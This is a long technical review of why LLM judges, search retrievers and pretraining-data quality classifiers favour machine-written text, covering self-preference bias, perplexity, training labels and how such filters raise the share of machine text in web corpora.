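One likely reason for family effects is that related models make similar mistakes. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models resemble strong judges and deserve high scores, which explains part of the correlation, but the link remained when the team held accuracy constant. It was stronger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. If this explanation is right, family matters only because related models are similar, and a judge may also favour an unrelated model that makes similar mistakes.

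*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how shared errors inflate scores on questions with known answers. If a judge model has learned the same falsehood as the writer model, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it marks the writer's mistake as correct. Judges in that study overstated the accuracy of weaker models, and most of all that of models from the same company or family. A scorer of web pages could pass shared errors in the same way, but human pages contain common misconceptions too, so shared errors explain leniency towards particular mistakes better than they explain a preference for machine-written text.

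### Predictable text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, because the text is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ))*,

where *p(wᵢ)* is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. A model tends to pick likely tokens when it writes, so its own output has low perplexity for it, and so may the output of other models that learned from similar text.

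Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that perplexity is what lies behind self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, where people ask a question, read answers by two models and vote. They defined the bias of a judge as

*bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one)*.

GPT-4 agreed with human voters in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94.5 per cent) where they preferred its answer, and in 118 of the 278 cases (42.5 per cent) where they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of eight models. Three of the others had negative values.

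This measure treats every human vote as correct, so it overstates the bias of strong models. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the better answer nine times in ten. GPT-4 then gets 820 votes, 10 of them mistakes, and its rivals get 180, 90 of them mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 810 of the 820 votes for GPT-4 but only 90 of the 180 against it, giving it a bias score of 0.49. In the real data GPT-4 won 88 per cent of the votes, so voters' mistakes could account for much of the 0.52.

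The perplexity analysis does not depend on this measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in perplexity (how much more predictable one answer was than the other) and compared how often people and judges chose the more predictable answer. Four of the six open models favoured it more than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these models chose their own answers about as often as anyone else's, which suggests that familiarity accounted for their self-preference. The team could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so this explanation is untested for it. A later test with Llama models found the same tendency to favour predictable answers.

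Newer data suggest that perplexity explains much, but not all, of the own-text and family effects. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the average token a probability of about one half in a related model's answer and about one quarter in an unrelated model's answer. When they controlled for this, the family effect fell by 61 per cent (from 0.299 to 0.116) but remained significant. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of texts that each judge found most predictable, judges still favoured their own output on programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48, but showed almost no preference on medical conversations, with a ratio of 1.03.

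All of this evidence is correlational. Clear, well-organised text is usually predictable too, so a judge that rewarded clarity would appear to reward low perplexity. Awuni and colleagues point out that a proper test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

### Small judges and machine summaries

The general preference also appears in models small enough to grade text with little compute. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine judges of about 1 to 12 billion parameters on summaries from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum. They kept only the 562 articles whose human summary had between 95 and 105 words and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words, so that length could not decide the result. A judge's choice counted only if it picked the same summary in both orders of presentation. The judges made more than 94,000 choices.

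The judges rarely preferred the human summary. Fang and colleagues used standard scores for shared words and phrases to compare the two summaries, and found that all but the smallest judge preferred the machine summary more strongly as its wording moved away from the human one. When the summaries shared many phrases, the judges mostly chose by the order in which the summaries appeared, rather than favouring the human one. Mistral 7B chose the machine version less than a quarter of the time once the overlap score passed 0.5.

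A judge that responds to machine-like wording would produce this pattern, since a summary that copies the human phrases has less room for its own style. But overlap measures content as well as wording. Most of the high-overlap summaries came from models told to rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases, so they also kept its choice of facts. A low-overlap summary may have picked better or worse facts from the article, and Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings that would show which. The strongest hint that style matters is that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge showed much the same pattern on summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model as a Mistral judge did. Such a small model is unlikely to beat people on content that often, though it could beat a badly written reference.

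### Search rankers as a second test

Researchers can test these explanations more cleanly in search engines, where they can retrain the rankers and observe what changes. A dense retriever is an embedding model that turns text into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how well their lists match the query's. It is about as small as the distilled classifiers that filter corpora and, like them, generates no text, so it cannot prefer its own. Yet many retrievers rank a machine paraphrase above the human passage it came from, a tendency known as source bias.

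In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that low perplexity causes the higher rank of machine-written text. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Human annotators found little difference in quality between the versions. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, and the ANCE retriever scored that text higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

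To estimate the size of the effect, they used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from a single fact, whether a person or a model wrote it. The second stage predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. The method is meant to remove differences in meaning between passages, and it gave a significant negative effect in 10 of the 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But the prediction from the first stage can take only two values, one for human text and one for machine text. The result is therefore the same as

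*effect = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)*.

The regression assumes that perplexity is the only difference between machine and human versions that affects the retriever's scores, which is the point in dispute. If machine passages score 0.3 higher and their perplexity is 6 lower, the estimated effect is −0.05 per point of perplexity, even if the retriever responded only to tidy punctuation. The temperature experiment is better evidence because all its versions are machine text, though a high temperature also produces odd word choices.

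Wang and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining. Retrievers start out as language models that learn to fill in missing words, and this teaches them to track how predictable text is. If so, a retriever should favour machine text before anyone trains it to rank. Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested this in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, using retrievers that had not yet learned from relevance labels. They then trained the same models on MS MARCO, the standard collection of search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. The table shows the preference for the top-ranked passage on two datasets, SciFact and NQ320K. Scores run from −200 (only machine versions rank first) to +200 (only human versions do).

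| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| AugTriever, first version | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, second version | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

The retrievers had no common preference before training on MS MARCO, but afterwards seven of the eight figures showed a preference for machine text. Xion and Nejdl write that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, which is a little too strong, because in three cases the training weakened an existing preference for it. The AugTriever results on SciFact also rest on small numbers. After training, these models ranked the right human passage first for only about 9 of 300 queries, and the right machine passage first for about 20.

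The choice of training text had a large effect on whether retrievers favoured human or machine text. When Xion and Nejdl trained the same four retrievers on the human passages of NQ320K, all of them favoured human text on that dataset, Contriever by +96.4. When they trained Contriever on machine paraphrases of those passages, it favoured machine text, with a figure of −49.7.

They also measured perplexity with the retrievers themselves. They reattached the part of the original language model that predicts missing words and checked whether each retriever ranked higher the passage that was more predictable by its own measure. It did so about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42 per cent of the time for Contriever on SciFact. The word-predicting part was made for the original model and may work poorly with the retrained one, which weakens the test. Still, if perplexity were the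 main cause, some sign of it should have appeared.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, explain how relevance labels could teach a preference for machine text. They compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five that were trained to rank using relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, although some of the differences were small. The other eight varied, but three of them moved towards machine text when trained on MS MARCO.

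The preference for machine text appears to come from the training labels. In MS MARCO, the passages that annotators marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Machine paraphrases differ from their human originals in the same two ways. A retriever learns whatever separates relevant passages from the others, including these surface features, and later applies it to machine text. MS MARCO dates from 2016, so a scorer can learn to prefer machine prose from examples that people wrote.

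Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the irrelevant passages in the training data. When these were relevant to some other query, and so had surface features similar to those of the relevant passages, the average preference for machine text was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they were chosen from the whole collection because they looked like good matches, it was 0.109. However, the first choice made the ranking worse. The team also found that rewriting a passage by machine shifts the list of numbers that represents it in a consistent direction, similar to the shift from irrelevant to relevant passages. Removing that direction cut the preference by a third to nine tenths, depending on the retriever.

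Across 57.6 million pairs of query and passage, perplexity correlated very weakly with the scores (between −0.021 and −0.033), so it accounts for at most about a thousandth of their variation. Most of that variation comes from topic, and a small effect can still decide which of two versions of a passage scores higher. But the retraining results fit better with perplexity as one sign of a wider set of surface features than as the only cause. Language-model judges may differ, because they keep the ability to predict text and nobody has run the same retraining experiment on them.

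### Length, formatting and grammar

Length is the easiest of these features to check, and it does not explain the preference. When Fang and colleagues held length constant, the judges still chose the machine summaries. In Huang and colleagues' data the machine passages were often shorter than the human ones, and when the team lengthened them the retrievers still favoured them, though by a different margin. Pombal and colleagues did find that self-preference grew with answer length on programming tasks and medical conversations, perhaps because longer answers are harder to judge.

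Formatting and manner probably matter more. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of style on open-ended questions. By Żatuchin's account, the judges' self-preference fell by a third to a half when both answers were rewritten in one style. Wataoka and colleagues give an example of how style can differ. Asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5 listed ten, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave a similar list. People preferred the plain answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Measures of length or topic would not detect a preference for such a disclaimer. Awuni and colleagues found that general similarity in meaning and style between judge and writer did not predict the verdicts, but their measure does not capture lists, headings or hedging.

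Clean grammar has the least direct evidence. It very likely raises scores, because it makes text more predictable and the FineWeb-Edu rubric explicitly rewards coherent writing. However, none of these experiments corrected only the mistakes in a human text. Without that test, a higher score for the machine rewrite of a messy human page could reflect either correct spelling or chatbot phrasing.

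## How small classifiers acquire the preference

A distilled classifier gets any preference for machine prose from its training examples or from the embedding model underneath it, much as search rankers got theirs from relevance labels. Many developers have a judge grade a sample of web pages and fit the classifier to the grades, as the FineWeb-Edu team did. Others collect texts that they consider good and train the classifier to tell these apart from ordinary web pages. Both methods can favour machine prose, the first because the judge may already overrate it, and the second because a language model may have written most of the good examples.

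### Copying a judge's scores

When a developer fits a classifier to 410,000 graded pages, most of the noise in the grades cancels out, but the judge's biases remain. If the judge adds half a point for polished prose, the classifier will also add something for polish, as long as the list of numbers that represents each page captures some of it. It will probably add less than half a point, because the list captures polish imperfectly.

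Fitting the classifier can also create a preference that the judge never had. Web pages with real educational substance tend to read like textbooks. They define their terms, stay on topic and avoid the first person. A judge might give such a page a 4 for its substance alone, but the regression is fitted only to the text and the grade, so it gives weight to every feature that goes with high grades, including the textbook style. This does little harm on ordinary pages, where style and substance usually occur together. But when a rewriter puts a page that teaches nothing into textbook style, the classifier scores it too high.

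A developer can reduce an inherited bias by using a better judge or a stricter rubric, but removing the shortcut takes training pages whose style and substance vary independently. To tell which problem a classifier has, a researcher can score the same pairs of human and machine versions with both the judge and the classifier. If the judge's preference gap is near zero and the classifier's is 0.3, the classifier acquired the gap in training.

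### The Wikipedia-style rewriting experiment

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested such classifiers on their Wikipedia-style rewrites of 100,000 FineWeb pages, but did not run the judges on the same pairs. They instructed the rewriter, Qwen2.5 72B, to keep all the facts, even unimportant ones, add nothing new, preserve exact dates, names and places, and stay within 10 per cent of the original length, so that only style and formatting should differ. The table gives the average scores before and after the rewrite, and its last column gives the share of pages that scored 2 or lower before and 3 or higher after.

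| Classifier | Judge behind it | Original | Rewrite | Rise | Newly passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 70B | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | Nemotron 340B | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The 6 per cent figure for FineWeb-Edu comes from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7 per cent, including in the version Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz published at the ACL conference in July 2026. The lower figure may be a share of all pages and the higher one a share of rejected pages. The classifier kept 7.5 per cent of Hugging Face's held-out pages, and if it kept the same share here, 6.4 per cent of all pages would be 6.9 per cent of the rejected ones. That is only a guess, but the argument holds with either figure.

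Both shares are large compared with the 7.5 per cent of pages that the classifier already keeps. Rewriting every page in Wikipedia style would let in nearly as many additional pages as the filter admits now. The net gain would be somewhat smaller, because the shares count only the pages that moved up. Any rewrite shifts a score a little, so some pages that had passed probably fell below 3.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier had the smallest average rise of the three, but at a stricter threshold of 4 it still let through about 1 per cent of the rewrites, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz judge it the least effective at keeping undeserving pages out of the highest scores. The average rise can be small even when a few pages rise enough to cross a threshold.

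They also checked whether the effect was confined to certain subjects. Using an NVIDIA model that sorts text into 26 domains, they sampled 20,000 pages from each domain and scored the originals and rewrites with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The rewrites had a higher average score in all 26 domains. Science pages scored among the highest in both versions, as one would expect of an educational score. In Books and Literature, roughly three quarters of the rewrites scored above the median of the originals. The classifier also scores some subjects higher than others, which is a separate bias. Filtering at a threshold of 3 or 4 over-represents some domains whatever the style and leaves developers little text from the others.

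Three printed examples show how the scores moved. A lesson plan on binary code scored 4.17 before the rewrite and 4.15 after it, with nothing to gain because it already read like teaching material. A blogger's invitation to readers to reply to her haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still short of the pass mark. A customer's review of a chocolate-flavoured tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, so after rounding it would enter the corpus as a 3. The rewritten review is titled "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and reports in the third person that "a user" steeped the tea three times. The original had no menu or advertisement to remove. Neither version contains anything for a school lesson, and it would be hard to justify more than 1 point for either under the FineWeb-Edu rubric.

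The tea review is the clearest sign that the classifier uses a shortcut. Nothing in the rubric justifies rating the rewrite close to a textbook introduction, though Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report a judge's score for it. They chose the review to illustrate their point, and it is an extreme case, with a rise more than seven times the average.

### What caused the rise

The average rise of 0.3 to 0.4 points has several possible causes besides style. Removing clutter is one, but the design limits its effect. FineWeb's rules had already discarded the worst pages, and a model that must keep every fact and the original length can drop little. In the lesson plan, for example, the rewrite kept the clip art credits and gave them their own heading.

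The order of the text could matter more, because the classifiers read only the start of a long page. If the original opens with a greeting, a date and a remark about the weather, and the rewrite opens with a definition, the classifier scores different material even though both versions contain the same facts. Part of the rise in scores on long pages may therefore come from moving the substance forward. Measuring this part requires scoring the short pages separately.

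The rewrites also changed some content despite the prompt. The reviewer made her tea "yesterday", but in the rewrite the user made it "recently". The rewritten lesson plan ends with a new sentence recommending it to educators. Such a claim might raise an educational score, although it did not here. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting at this scale produces inaccuracies, and they treat their numbers as approximate. They did not measure how faithful the rewrites were.

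Their comparison cannot separate the effect of machine wording from the effect of Wikipedia's style. The scores might have risen just as much if a human editor had turned the same pages into encyclopedia articles. The experiment had no control group of human-written articles on the same facts, which would show how much of the rise comes from the genre. It also had no machine rewrites in another style, such as a chatty forum post, which would show whether machine wording raises scores without the genre. The results support the narrower conclusion that these classifiers favour encyclopedic presentation, as the paper's title suggests. That conclusion is still serious for a developer who already rewrites pages with a Wikipedia-style prompt, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-CC, because the prompt produces the kind of text that scores higher.

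The agreement among the three classifiers is also limited evidence that language-model judges share a preference for this style. The judges came from Meta, Mistral and NVIDIA, but they graded the same 460,000 pages, and all three classifiers use the same embedding model. Any tendency of that model to place encyclopedic text near educational text would affect all three classifiers, whatever the judges preferred. Repeating the test with classifiers built on a different embedding model would help to decide between these explanations.

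### The check against human raters

To test whether the classifiers' failings began with the judge, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students from a language processing course each rate the same 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu rubric. On average, the students scored the documents 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later model than the one that graded FineWeb-Edu's training pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that a significant part of the classifiers' failings comes from the judge's grades.

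The result is good evidence that the judge was lenient on these documents, but leniency is not the same as a preference for machine text. A judge that gave every page 0.77 points too much would have no preference gap at all, and a developer could correct for it by raising the threshold. What would establish a preference is a difference between two differences:

*(judge − people, on rewrites) − (judge − people, on originals)*.

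If the judge scores rewrites 1.0 point higher than the raters do and originals 0.5 higher, it overrates the rewritten style by half a point relative to originals. The published figure is a single average over 100 documents, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call "webpages" without stating whether they included rewrites, so readers cannot work out separate gaps for rewrites and originals.

The choice of documents probably exaggerates the judge's leniency as well. They began with the pages whose classifier scores had changed most in the rewriting experiment, where scoring is least stable, and picked a sample with equal numbers at every score the judge gave. Most pages on the open web score 0 or 1, so this sample has far more high scorers than a random one, and a high score from a noisy judge is often partly luck. Suppose pages deserve 1.2 on average and only 60 per cent of the variation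 in the judge's scores reflects real differences. Pages to which the judge gives an average of 2.5 would then deserve about 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.3, or 2.0, so careful raters would score them half a point lower even if the judge had no bias. These numbers are invented, but the effect is familiar and makes the judge look more lenient than it is. A random sample of pages would give a smaller and more trustworthy figure.

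### When looking machine-written counted against a page

The other way to build a classifier is to train it on examples instead of grades, and the resulting preference can run in either direction. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (Bahri, Metzler and colleagues, 2020), written at Google before chatbots were widely used, treated resemblance to machine text as a sign of a bad page. It used two detectors that distinguished human writing from the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One was OpenAI's own detector. The other looked up how highly GPT-2 ranked each token of a page among its possible choices, counted how many ranks fell into each of four groups, and fed the counts to a simple regression.

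For each of two detectors, Bahri and colleagues took 35 long web pages rated least likely to be machine-written, 35 from the middle and 35 rated most likely. Two people scored each page 0 if it was incomprehensible or inconsistent, 1 if it was understandable but badly written, and 2 if it was reasonably well written. These scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings from OpenAI's detector and 0.71 with those from the other. A classifier the team had trained to catch spam email reached only 0.45 and 0.50 on the same pages. The correlations would be lower on a random sample, because the team chose pages only from the extremes and middle of the scale. When they ran OpenAI's detector over 500 million web pages, the text that looked most machine-like included garbled advertising stuffed with search terms, poor machine translation and sites that sell essays to students.

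Most of that material probably did not come from GPT-2. It resembled GPT-2's output because both were incoherent. Four years later, language models were writing fluent answers, and builders of open corpora began using them as examples of good text. A classifier trained to separate these answers from web pages does nearly the same task as the 2020 detectors, but resembling machine-written text now counts in a page's favour rather than against it.

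### Learning from machine-written examples

The best-known classifier of this kind belongs to DCLM, the open corpus that *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes. Some of its positive examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers largely generated by GPT models. The rest are questions and upvoted answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples are random pages from a web corpus. The classifier uses fastText, which represents a document by the words it contains. The DCLM team added pairs of neighbouring words, which helped a little. Such a classifier is fast enough to run over billions of pages, but it cannot follow an argument or check a fact, and it can judge quality only through vocabulary.

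Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what such a score measures. Let *g(x)* be the probability of document *x* among the good examples and *o(x)* its probability among ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives

*s(x) = g(x) ÷ (g(x) + o(x))*.

The score depends only on the ratio *g(x)/o(x)* and rises with it, so a document scores highly when it is much more typical of the good examples than of the web.

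Machine wording can therefore raise a page's score without any judge. Suppose that "it is important to note" appears in 2 per cent of the good examples, because chatbots use it often, and in 0.1 per cent of web pages. If the rest of the page stays the same, the phrase makes the ratio 20 times larger. A page that scored 0.05 without it would score 0.51 with it, although the phrase tells the reader nothing. The percentages are invented, and in a real classifier thousands of words and word pairs each add or subtract a little, but they all work in this way. By the same reasoning, the effect should shrink if developers draw their ordinary pages from newer crawls, because *o(x)* rises as chatbot phrases become common on the web, and the phrases then separate the two groups less well.

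Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) built *GneissWeb*, a corpus from IBM Research, using the DCLM classifier and their own fastText classifier, which they trained on 400,000 documents. The 200,000 good examples were 190,000 documents from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by Mixtral 8x7B, and 10,000 web pages that Mixtral 8x22B had rated at least 4 out of 5 for educational quality. The 200,000 bad examples were web pages that Mixtral 8x22B had rated 2 or less. Assuming that hardly any of the rejected pages were machine-written, a classifier that had learned only to recognise Mixtral's writing would label 390,000 documents correctly, or 97.5 per cent. Learning anything else about quality would barely improve its accuracy on the training data. The classifier performs well as a filter, which suggests that features of Mixtral's textbooks,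 such as complete sentences and orderly exposition, also distinguish useful web pages.

IBM's filter combines the two classifiers with a readability formula and other checks, and keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Because it is this lenient, a bias towards machine prose changes the outcome for fewer pages than it would in a filter that keeps one page in ten.

*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models for phones and similar devices, combined both ways of building a classifier. Its good examples included web data that a language model had scored above 4, the two DCLM sources, real educational materials and textbook-style text that a language model had written.

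Other developers have avoided tying quality so closely to machine authorship. The classifier for a Chinese corpus, *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), learned from Wikipedia entries, e-books, poetry, news articles and question-and-answer pairs, and human raters found more of its documents acceptable as the score rose. Training on human-written examples doesn't guarantee that a classifier will avoid the preference, as the results with search rankers showed. In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for documents that combine text and images. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write the text at all four levels of quality, so the classifier could not use machine authorship to tell good from bad. Their only human-written examples were 4,000 captions, all of which they labelled good. Their prompts for the lower levels asked for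 writing errors, so fluent text still scores higher, but a fluent human page can score nearly as well as a machine-written one.

### Whether the selected pages resemble the examples

It would be natural to expect that a filter with chatbot answers as its model fills the corpus with chatbot-like pages. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this is not quite what happens. They used several sets of good examples, among them DCLM's mixture and OpenOrca, a collection of tasks with explanations by GPT models. With each set they filtered a large web corpus, RedPajama-V2, at different levels of strictness, and trained models of 350 million parameters on what remained. They then measured how well each model predicted the good examples themselves. For a model that had learned its training data perfectly, the average prediction error would be

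*error = H(good) + KL(good ‖ filtered)*,

where *H(good)* is a constant that measures how unpredictable the good examples are and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the filtered corpus departs from them.

As the filter became stricter, the models' error in predicting the examples fell at first and then rose for every set except one, which came from ARC-Easy, a test the team also used to evaluate the models. The error would have kept falling if filtering brought the corpus steadily closer to the examples. For OpenOrca, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web did.

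The ratio in the formula explains this. Nait Saada and colleagues divided another set of examples, KnowledgePile, into tenths by score. Strict filtering improved prediction of the top tenth throughout and made prediction of the bottom tenth sharply worse. The filter was selecting pages close to the examples least like the web and moving away from the rest. If the examples are chatbot answers, the filter should move towards whatever chatbots write that people on the web do not, although the team did not run this test on chatbot answers.

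This is somewhat reassuring for the web as it was. RedPajama-V2 comes from a period when chatbots wrote few pages, so a strict filter found little that closely matched its examples. A pool that contains machine rewrites has more pages with a high ratio, and the same filter would accept many of them. The experiment did not include such a pool, so the size of this effect can only be inferred from the formula.

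Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score measures quality in a sense that matters for training. They called one set of text cleaner than a second if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. When they made graded sets by scrambling the words of some documents, models trained on less scrambled text were mostly better even at predicting more scrambled text. They then graded real pages with a classifier whose good examples came from OpenOrca, and no such order appeared. They conclude that the score has more to do with style or subject than with quality. Their definition of quality is demanding, and these filters do raise test results, but the finding supports the suspicion that the classifier ranks pages by style.

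### Question-and-answer form

The DCLM classifier chiefly favours text in the form of a question with a direct answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the classifier's good examples are instructions and answers, with little resembling an encyclopedia or a book. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText classifier with the same recipe and examined the documents it gave a zero probability of being good. Many were well-formed, informative texts in the style of news articles. News is common on the web but nearly absent from the good examples, which lowers its score. A fluent machine-written news story could therefore score close to zero with this classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not include the DCLM classifier in their experiment, so their Wikipedia result can't be assumed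 to hold for it. Rewrites in question-and-answer form, one of the styles NVIDIA's rewriter produced for Nemotron-CC, are the most likely to benefit.

A test with examination questions supports the same conclusion. In *GAPERON*, a report on French and English models from the research institute Inria in Paris, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) estimated that 24 per cent of questions from the MMLU examination appeared word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, against 1 per cent for its predecessor. These figures are rough because the search also caught generic questions that could appear anywhere. OLMo 2's developers had filtered the data with the DCLM classifier, and Godey and colleagues suspected that the filter was partly responsible.

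In one experiment, 35 test items were hidden among 99,965 FineWeb documents. Fifteen were from MMLU, ten from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ten from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents. The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5 per cent. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the items high, though less consistently. If a developer keeps only the top 5 per cent and all the leaked items are in it, the items' share of the corpus grows 20-fold.

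People wrote most of these questions, so the ranking cannot reflect a preference for machine-written text, but it shows how much a text's form can matter. The test is small, and it overstates the classifiers' apparent preference for examination questions, because a leaked question on the web usually appears alongside other material. Even so, the benchmark gains that developers use to choose their filters may mislead them, since a filter that concentrates leaked test questions would raise some of those scores whether or not the rest of the text was better.

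Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not rank the items noticeably higher. Like FineWeb-Edu's classifier, it learned from a language model's grades, in this case those Llama 3.1 70B gave to 500,000 English and French documents. The difference is its rubric, which covers accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness but does not mention school. A developer can thus reduce one unwanted preference by rewording the instructions to the model that assigns the grades. It is unclear whether this also reduces a preference for machine-written prose, because the rubric still rewards clarity and grammar, which a rewriter improves most in a rough page, and Godey and colleagues did not score any rewrites.

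## How the preference changes what a corpus contains

A classifier's preference for machine-written prose changes a corpus only by affecting which pages near the score threshold are kept. To estimate how much machine-written text ends up in the corpus, a developer needs to know how much was in the pool of candidate pages and how often the filter passes machine-written and human-written pages.

### Odds before and after a filter

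Let *p* be the share of machine text in the pool, *rₘ* the fraction of machine pages that pass the filter and *rₕ* the fraction of human pages that pass. The share of machine text after filtering is

*p′ = p·rₘ ÷ (p·rₘ + (1 − p)·rₕ)*.

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the number of machine pages for each human page:

*p′ ÷ (1 − p′) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [rₘ ÷ rₕ]*.

A filter multiplies the odds that a page is machine-written by the ratio of the machine pass rate to the human pass rate. In a pool of 1,000 pages, 100 of them machine-written, the starting odds are 1 to 9. If 10 per cent of the human pages and 15 per cent of the machine pages pass, 90 human and 15 machine pages remain, and the machine share rises from 10 to 14.3 per cent. If machine pages instead pass at three times the human rate, 30 of them remain and their share rises to 25 per cent.

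A filter that passed only 1 per cent of human pages and 1.5 per cent of machine pages would leave the same 14.3 per cent share of machine pages, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. When a developer runs one filter after another, the ratios multiply. Two filters that each pass machine pages 1.5 times as often as human pages, with the second ratio measured on the survivors of the first, multiply the odds that a page is machine-written by 2.25 and raise the machine share from 10 to 20 per cent.

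### A small gap and a high threshold

A preference gap does not give the pass rates directly. The shape of the score distribution links the two. As an illustration, take the FineWeb-Edu averages from the Wikipedia-style experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. Let human scores follow a bell curve around 1.2 and machine scores the same curve around 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.9. With that spread, 7.4 per cent of human pages reach a threshold of 3, close to the share that the classifier kept in Hugging Face's own test. The ratio of pass rates is then

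*rₘ ÷ rₕ = Q((t − 1.5) ÷ 0.9) ÷ Q((t − 1.2) ÷ 0.9)*,

where *Q(z)* is the share of a bell curve that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its average. The classifier rounds its scores, so *t* is 2.5 for a threshold of 3. All figures in the table except the ratio are percentages.

| Threshold | Human pages passing | Machine pages passing | Ratio | Machine share after, from 10 | Machine share after, from 24 |
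|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2 | 86.7 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 25.9 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 13.1 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 16.6 | 36.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 21.6 | 43.9 |

The gap is 0.3 points in every row, but its effect grows with the threshold. A bell curve thins out quickly above its average, so very few human pages pass a high threshold, and a small shift adds many machine pages by comparison. The model predicts that rewriting adds 5.9 per cent of pages at a threshold of 3 and 0.8 per cent at 4, close to the figures of about 6 and 1 per cent that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found newly passing. The match is partly luck, because their figures leave out pages that moved down and real scores are more lopsided than a bell curve.

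Developers who keep a fixed share of the pool lose human pages as well. If a developer keeps the top 7.4 per cent of a pool that is 24 per cent machine text, the machine pages raise the raw-score cutoff from 2.5 to about 2.6. Only 6.2 per cent of the human pages then pass, compared with 7.4 per cent if machine pages scored like human ones, a loss of about one in six.

### Machine text in Common Crawl

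The best estimate of how much machine text is in the pool comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of these pages (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4) contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards, it was about 11 per cent in January 2025 and 2 per cent in February 2023.

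The same classifier therefore raises the share of machine text by more percentage points in a new crawl than in an old one. With the ratio of 1.8 from the table, a pool with 2 per cent machine text becomes a corpus with 3.5 per cent, which a developer could ignore, but a pool with 24 per cent becomes a corpus with 36 per cent. Most of the filters in use date from 2024, when the web held far less machine text than it does now.

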